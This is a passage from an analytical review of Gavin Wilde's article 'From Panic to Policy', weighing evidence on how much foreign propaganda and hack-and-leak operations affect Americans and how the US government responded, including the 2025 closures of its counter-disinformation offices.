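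*From Panic to Policy* allows for effects like these. Wilde writes that where propaganda works, its effects are likely to be "indirect and emergent", meaning bound up with other social and political developments, and he suggests that looking for single causes is fruitless. The Bugatti story is a counterexample, because one distinctive word let researchers trace a burst of conversation to one campaign. His point holds up much better for a vote in Congress or a long decline in public support, which have many other causes.

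### When the documents are real

Rid thinks the focus on social media distracts from hack-and-leak, the theft and release of private documents. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. Wilde's article barely discusses leaks, although they fit its definition of propaganda.

Mercier's reasons why mass persuasion fails mostly don't apply to leaks, because genuine emails are good evidence and people hear about them from news organisations they trust. Journalists may also have sound reasons to publish leaks. Rid told Hendrix about German reporters who covered American nuclear targeting plans even though they were almost certain that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had supplied the plans. They were probably authentic, and the public had an interest in knowing about them.

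In the same interview, Olga Belogolova, who used to lead Meta's policy work on influence operations, cited a Stanford study of the 2016 leaks that found the operation's social media posts drew little attention until journalists reported on the leaked material. She contrasted this with the 2017 leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, when a media blackout kept the contents out of the French news and the first stories were about who had done the hacking.

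The comparison suggests that editors have a lot of control over how far a leak spreads, but it is not a clean test. Macron's emails appeared less than two days before the vote, and he won by about 32 points. The Democratic committee's emails came out more than three months before the American election. They showed staff favouring Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the leak led the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, to announce her resignation within two days. Its effect on votes is much harder to isolate, because so much else happened before November.

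### When the reaction does the damage

Propaganda can also have second-order effects, which come from a society's reaction to an operation rather than from the operation's messages. Just before the 2018 midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency put up a website where it told Americans that they were powerless to stop it. The agency made the site easy to trace, and Belogolova thinks it wanted people to know who was responsible. This could work without anyone believing a false story, as long as Americans believed that the agency could control their elections.

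Belogolova was then a threat analyst at Facebook, where policymakers and others sent her hashtags they thought were Russian campaigns. Most turned out to come from Americans talking to one another. Mistakes like this can lead officials to dismiss citizens' own views as a foreign plot.

To support his warning about overreaction, Wilde cites studies suggesting that alarm about online manipulation may itself reduce faith in democracy and make people more willing to accept limits on speech. If they are right, foreign propaganda can do serious harm by frightening enough people, even if it persuades no one. This is consistent with his claim that its direct effects are small.

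The claim that warnings about propaganda can lower trust in democracy is harder to reconcile with Wilde's wider doubts about media influence. Officials and journalists spread these warnings through the media, so if the warnings lower trust, media messages can change attitudes. Wilde could reply, following Mercier, that people are readier to believe familiar voices at home than strangers with fake accounts. That is a reasonable answer, but narrative laundering aims to get those familiar voices to repeat foreign propaganda.

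## What does the article ask of governments, and how was it received?

If alarm about propaganda helps propagandists, a government can limit the damage by reacting less. In *From Panic to Policy*, Wilde asks American officials to stop presuming that propaganda succeeds and to deliberately ignore more of it. He also wants them to keep military and security agencies away from problems that began at home, and to focus instead on earning citizens' trust.

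His warning against presuming success draws on work by Rory Cormac and other intelligence scholars. They argue that a covert operation succeeds when prominent observers judge that it met its sponsors' goals. An American official who announces that Russian trolls swung an election therefore makes the trolls' operation a success, even if it changed no votes.

Wilde takes the idea of deliberate ignoring from psychologists who recommend it as a skill for individual internet users. A citizen can scroll past a suspicious post, but a state's intelligence agency has to examine an operation before anyone can decide that it is safe to ignore. The advice therefore makes more sense for what officials say in public than for what their agencies monitor.

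As an alternative to fighting over information, Wilde points to a 2021 survey of citizens in 22 democracies by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By his account, it found that three things shape trust in institutions:

- **Access:** whether people have an equal chance to influence policy, particularly those who are poorer, less educated or from minorities.
- **Responsiveness:** whether policymakers act on citizens' concerns.
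- **Freedom from corruption:** whether people think cronies and special interests have captured the government.

The United States was not one of the 22 countries. A survey like this also can't establish that improving the conditions associated with trust would raise it. Wilde admits that none of the three is simple to fix, and argues only that the odds of success are no worse than those of curing human fallibility with technology.

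The corruption finding also blurs Wilde's line between domestic and foreign causes, because it concerns perceived corruption. Storm-1516 tried to make a government look corrupt with its stories about yachts and a Bugatti.

### How intervention can backfire

By 2020, the United States was using military, police, diplomatic, intelligence and economic tools against foreign attempts to undermine confidence in its elections. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, reportedly disrupted a Russian troll farm around the 2018 midterms. In 2020, intelligence officials warned the public about Russian influence efforts. Wilde thinks such measures risked spreading the Russians' messages in the United States and giving the people behind them undeserved prestige in Moscow.

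Wilde also worries that democracies will copy their opponents. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, reportedly created a small network of fake social media profiles to boost its messaging. Outsiders spotted them easily, and they looked much like the Russian accounts that had outraged Washington in 2016. Countries that might have joined the United States in condemning online propaganda could now accuse it of hypocrisy.

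At home, government agencies cannot credibly act as neutral judges of political speech because they answer to politicians. Privacy and free speech advocates distrusted the Department of Homeland Security's work against online disinformation. Officials' contacts with social media companies also led critics to accuse the government of soft censorship, or pressing companies to remove speech it could not legally ban.

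Wilde's other example is the TikTok bill. In his interview with Hendrix, he allowed that people could debate its merits, but he objected to a debate that treated Americans as "empty vessels" for foreign stories. Congress passed the bill in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement until January 2026, when a joint venture took over the American app, with ByteDance keeping a minority stake. None of the studies Wilde relies on tested what a foreign government could do with control of a platform's feed.

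Wilde's deeper objection is about accountability. He quotes the media scholar David Karpf, who argues that if voters are so easily duped, politicians have no need to satisfy them. Blaming a foreign culprit also lets leaders avoid asking why some communities were ready to believe a falsehood.

The examples show that these measures drew criticism, not that they lowered trust. Wilde holds people who fear propaganda to a stricter standard of causal evidence than he applies here. His footnote for the claim that intervention may backfire cites *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, in which the economist Albert Hirschman describes three stock arguments against reform: that it will do the opposite of what reformers want, that it will change nothing, and that it will endanger something valuable. Wilde uses versions of all three. Hirschman thought people used such arguments too readily, though he did not think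 they were always wrong.

### An experiment on alarmist warnings

Wilde refers to "recent studies" as evidence that alarmism does harm, but his footnote cites only one, *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024). In May 2022, they randomly divided 1,790 American adults into three groups. One read an alarmist article about online disinformation. Another read a balanced article, which cited the same research in almost the same words but added studies showing that false stories reach few people. The control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on 7-point scales.

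| Difference from the control group, in points | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that made-up news is a problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | no clear difference |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | no clear difference |
| Willingness to accept election results | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The alarmist article also did not clearly change support for democracy as a system of government. Its effects on satisfaction and on speech restrictions were small, about 3% of the scale, and the 95% intervals for both came within 0.01 points of zero. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, which makes the results more credible, but they tested the alarmist article on seven outcomes, so one false positive would not be surprising.

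The small size of these effects is a problem for Wilde's argument. If answers about satisfaction varied as much as answers about made-up news, a drop of 0.19 points is about 0.13 standard deviations, which is below the limit of 0.2 that Eady and colleagues used when testing the effect of Russian tweets. Wilde takes this effect seriously when alarmism causes it, but the study he cites to play down Russian propaganda could have missed one just as large.

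The participants also had to keep the article open for at least 30 seconds, and answered questions immediately afterwards. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the harm to build up as people see such warnings repeatedly, but it could fade within days, as the effects of single articles often do.

A similar experiment in Europe did not find the same harm. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues report preliminary results from Austria and the Czech Republic, with about 2,300 participants in each country. Alarmist messages increased polarisation compared with calmer ones but did not change satisfaction with democracy. Balanced messages made people more willing to speak up against falsehoods.

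The most useful finding for officials is that the balanced article reduced fear by nearly five times as much as the alarmist one raised it. This is partly because the control group was already worried, averaging 5.6 out of 7. Officials can evidently talk about disinformation without frightening people. But the balanced article did not make readers more satisfied with democracy, so better warnings are no substitute for the domestic reforms Wilde wants. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also exclude places such as Taiwan and Ukraine, where foreign campaigns are more intense and the danger may be greater.

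### When should a government act?

Wilde does not say how large the audience, how serious the harm or how strong the evidence should be before officials respond. This is the biggest gap in his advice, because nearly everyone thinks a government should respond to some fake accounts but not all.

A case from Africa shows why the threshold matters. James Rubin led the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. In a May 2024 panel that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Guarding the Ballot* (2024), he described a Russian plan to blame American research for dengue fever in West Africa and to accuse drug companies of experimenting on Africans. The center named the people involved before the campaign got going, and Rubin believed this had blunted it.

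Rubin offered no measurements and was impatient with people who asked for them. But a health rumour can do serious harm even if it persuades few people. One that leads one patient in a thousand to refuse HIV treatment could kill people, whereas changing that small a share of minds would matter only in an exceptionally close election. A sensible threshold for exposing a story would balance the harm to people who believe it against the risk that exposure will spread it further.

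Jon Bateman, one of Wilde's colleagues at Carnegie, told the same panel that a lack of measurement need not stop governments from acting against "things that are obviously concerning". He accepted that the best studies cast doubt on Russia's influence over voters in 2016. He also favoured paying for local journalism and media literacy, which he found more promising than tactical efforts such as removing fake accounts. Neither man was replying to Wilde, whose preferences are close to Bateman's.

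Building public trust does little to counter hack-and-leak operations, because it doesn't secure email servers and almost any organisation's private messages contain something embarrassing. Honest organisations do have less to hide, and the Democratic National Committee's emails were damaging partly because they showed favouritism. But protecting accounts and identifying the thieves is work for security agencies.

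Secret payments are a similar case. Warren and colleagues cite a French government analysis of 77 Storm-1516 stories, which found that paid influencers did most of the spreading. Investigators can look into a hidden foreign payment or a stolen password without deciding whether anybody's opinion is true. Wilde's objections apply much more strongly to policing speech than to policing this kind of conduct, and his advice would be easier to follow if he had separated the two.

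### How readers responded

Bill Wanlund reviewed the article in *Worried About Disinformation?*, a column for members of the Public Diplomacy Council of America. Wanlund, a retired Foreign Service officer who had often written about the threat from Russian and Chinese disinformation, called the article "refreshing". He said it showed, of disinformation, that "there's no evidence that it's working", which is a stronger claim than Wilde's that the effects remain unsettled. He also credited Wilde with the findings of the Twitter study, which was by Eady and colleagues.

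Security podcasts also discussed the article. The hosts of War on the Rocks' *Countering Foreign Media Manipulation. Or Not* used it to discuss how easily social media can manipulate citizens of democracies, and whether a more open, less hierarchical media system threatens national security. Wilde also discussed the article with Rick Landgraf, managing editor of the Texas National Security Review. Meduza's podcast covered, among other topics, the profit motive in counter-disinformation work and when playing down the threat becomes dangerous.

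### The *Foreign Affairs* essay

Wilde, Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster and Thomas Rid focused on that last question in a May 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They warned that officials who dismiss foreign influence operations leave the public unprepared, while exaggerating them advertises Russia's power and makes Americans suspicious of one another.

They objected that claims of Russian influence often came without evidence and blamed foreigners for disputes that began at home. Their examples of exaggeration came from both parties. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said that Russian propaganda had "infected a good chunk of my party's base". Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker, had said that some protesters calling for a ceasefire in Gaza were connected to Russia.

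The essay also adds an important fact to the argument over who started the yacht story. In July 2023, four months before the campaign's video appeared, JD Vance told a conservative conference that he did not want to impoverish grandparents "to send another yacht to Volodymyr Zelensky". This is good evidence that some on the American right already associated Zelenskyy with yachts. But Vance named no boats, prices or middlemen. The campaign supplied those details, which made the story look like reporting.

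Wilde called the effects of propaganda unsettled in the article, but in the essay he and his co-authors state without qualification that foreign disinformation does not influence a significant proportion of Americans, which the studies of 2016 cannot establish.

The essay gives more practical advice than the article on when to expose an operation. It says officials and researchers should first ask whether they have hard evidence they can share, whether exposure will revive the story, and whether it will damage trust in public institutions and the media. These questions partly fill the gap in Wilde's advice, but they cover only publicity, not other responses such as sanctions or arrests.

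The authors also suggest that Russian intelligence probably designs some operations to benefit from exposure. They point out that the Strategic Culture Foundation website kept publishing false stories after the US government had sanctioned it as a Russian intelligence front. This is weak evidence of design, since the site may have carried on because exposure did it little harm.

Warren and colleagues quote the essay's warning that a fixation on foreign disinformation can foster a "conspiratorial outlook", and agree that overstatement is dangerous. But they reply that nobody can tell an overstatement from a "clear-eyed assessment" without knowing how much these campaigns affect public discussion. Their point about indirect exposure also challenges the reasoning in *From Panic to Policy*, though they do not cite that article.

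Their data also show that fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 luxury-purchase stories, often quickly. The fact-checks may have helped the people who read them, but posts on X implying that Zelenskyy was corrupt still outnumbered posts debunking the idea by more than 27 to 1. Exposure did not stop the campaign, which kept releasing stories through 2024 after researchers publicly identified it in late 2023.

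### Washington closes its offices

In 2025, the second Trump administration dismantled much of the government's machinery for countering foreign propaganda. On 5 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the end of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which was created during Trump's first term (Fortune, *Trump DOJ dumps Biden-era task force seizing assets Russian oligarchs*, 2025). In her memo, which CyberScoop quoted, Bondi said the move would free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization".

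The State Department followed in April. Congress had let the Global Engagement Center's funding lapse at the end of 2024, and the Biden administration had moved its staff to a renamed office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) announced in *To Protect Free Speech, the Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled* that he was closing that office too, and accused bodies like it of nearly destroying America's tradition of free speech. He also said the office had wasted taxpayers' money, according to The Times of Israel's *Accusing it of targeting Americans, Rubio shutters office that tracks disinfo*.

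In August, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other parts of the intelligence community would absorb the Foreign Malign Influence Center's reduced functions. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference in American institutions, elections and society. A fact sheet from Gabbard's office, ODNI, called the center redundant because other intelligence units already monitored foreign interference. According to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*, Gabbard also said the previous administration had used the center to justify censoring political opponents.

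The officials' reasons partly resemble Wilde's argument. He too had warned that agencies cannot judge political speech neutrally and that constant vigilance takes attention from other work. But the officials' main complaint was that the offices had censored Americans or served one party, which would apply even if Russian propaganda were highly effective. Gabbard's claim of redundancy implies that someone should still monitor foreign propaganda. Wilde also wanted officials to focus on access, responsiveness and corruption, and closing an office does not address any of these. Nothing in the officials' stated reasons suggests that his article influenced them.

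Wilde and his co-authors had already distanced themselves from political attacks on the field. In May 2024, Hendrix asked how their critique differed from those of Elon Musk and the House committee under Jim Jordan, a Republican investigating what he called the weaponisation of government. Belogolova said that research into influence campaigns was valuable and that going after the researchers was dangerous. She also said government intelligence had helped platforms find operations they could not have found alone. Rid said that calling disinformation a hoax made a country easier to influence.

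Wilde condemned the harassment of "good faith researchers" but warned them that anyone who plays referee in a dispute about elections becomes "a player on the field" and should expect some political attacks.

Emerson Brooking, who studies foreign disinformation at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, disputed Gabbard's claim that the center's work was redundant and told reporters she was ending it "in all but name". If Brooking is right, the cuts make Wilde's advice harder to follow, because someone has to find an operation and judge how much harm it could do before officials can choose to ignore it.
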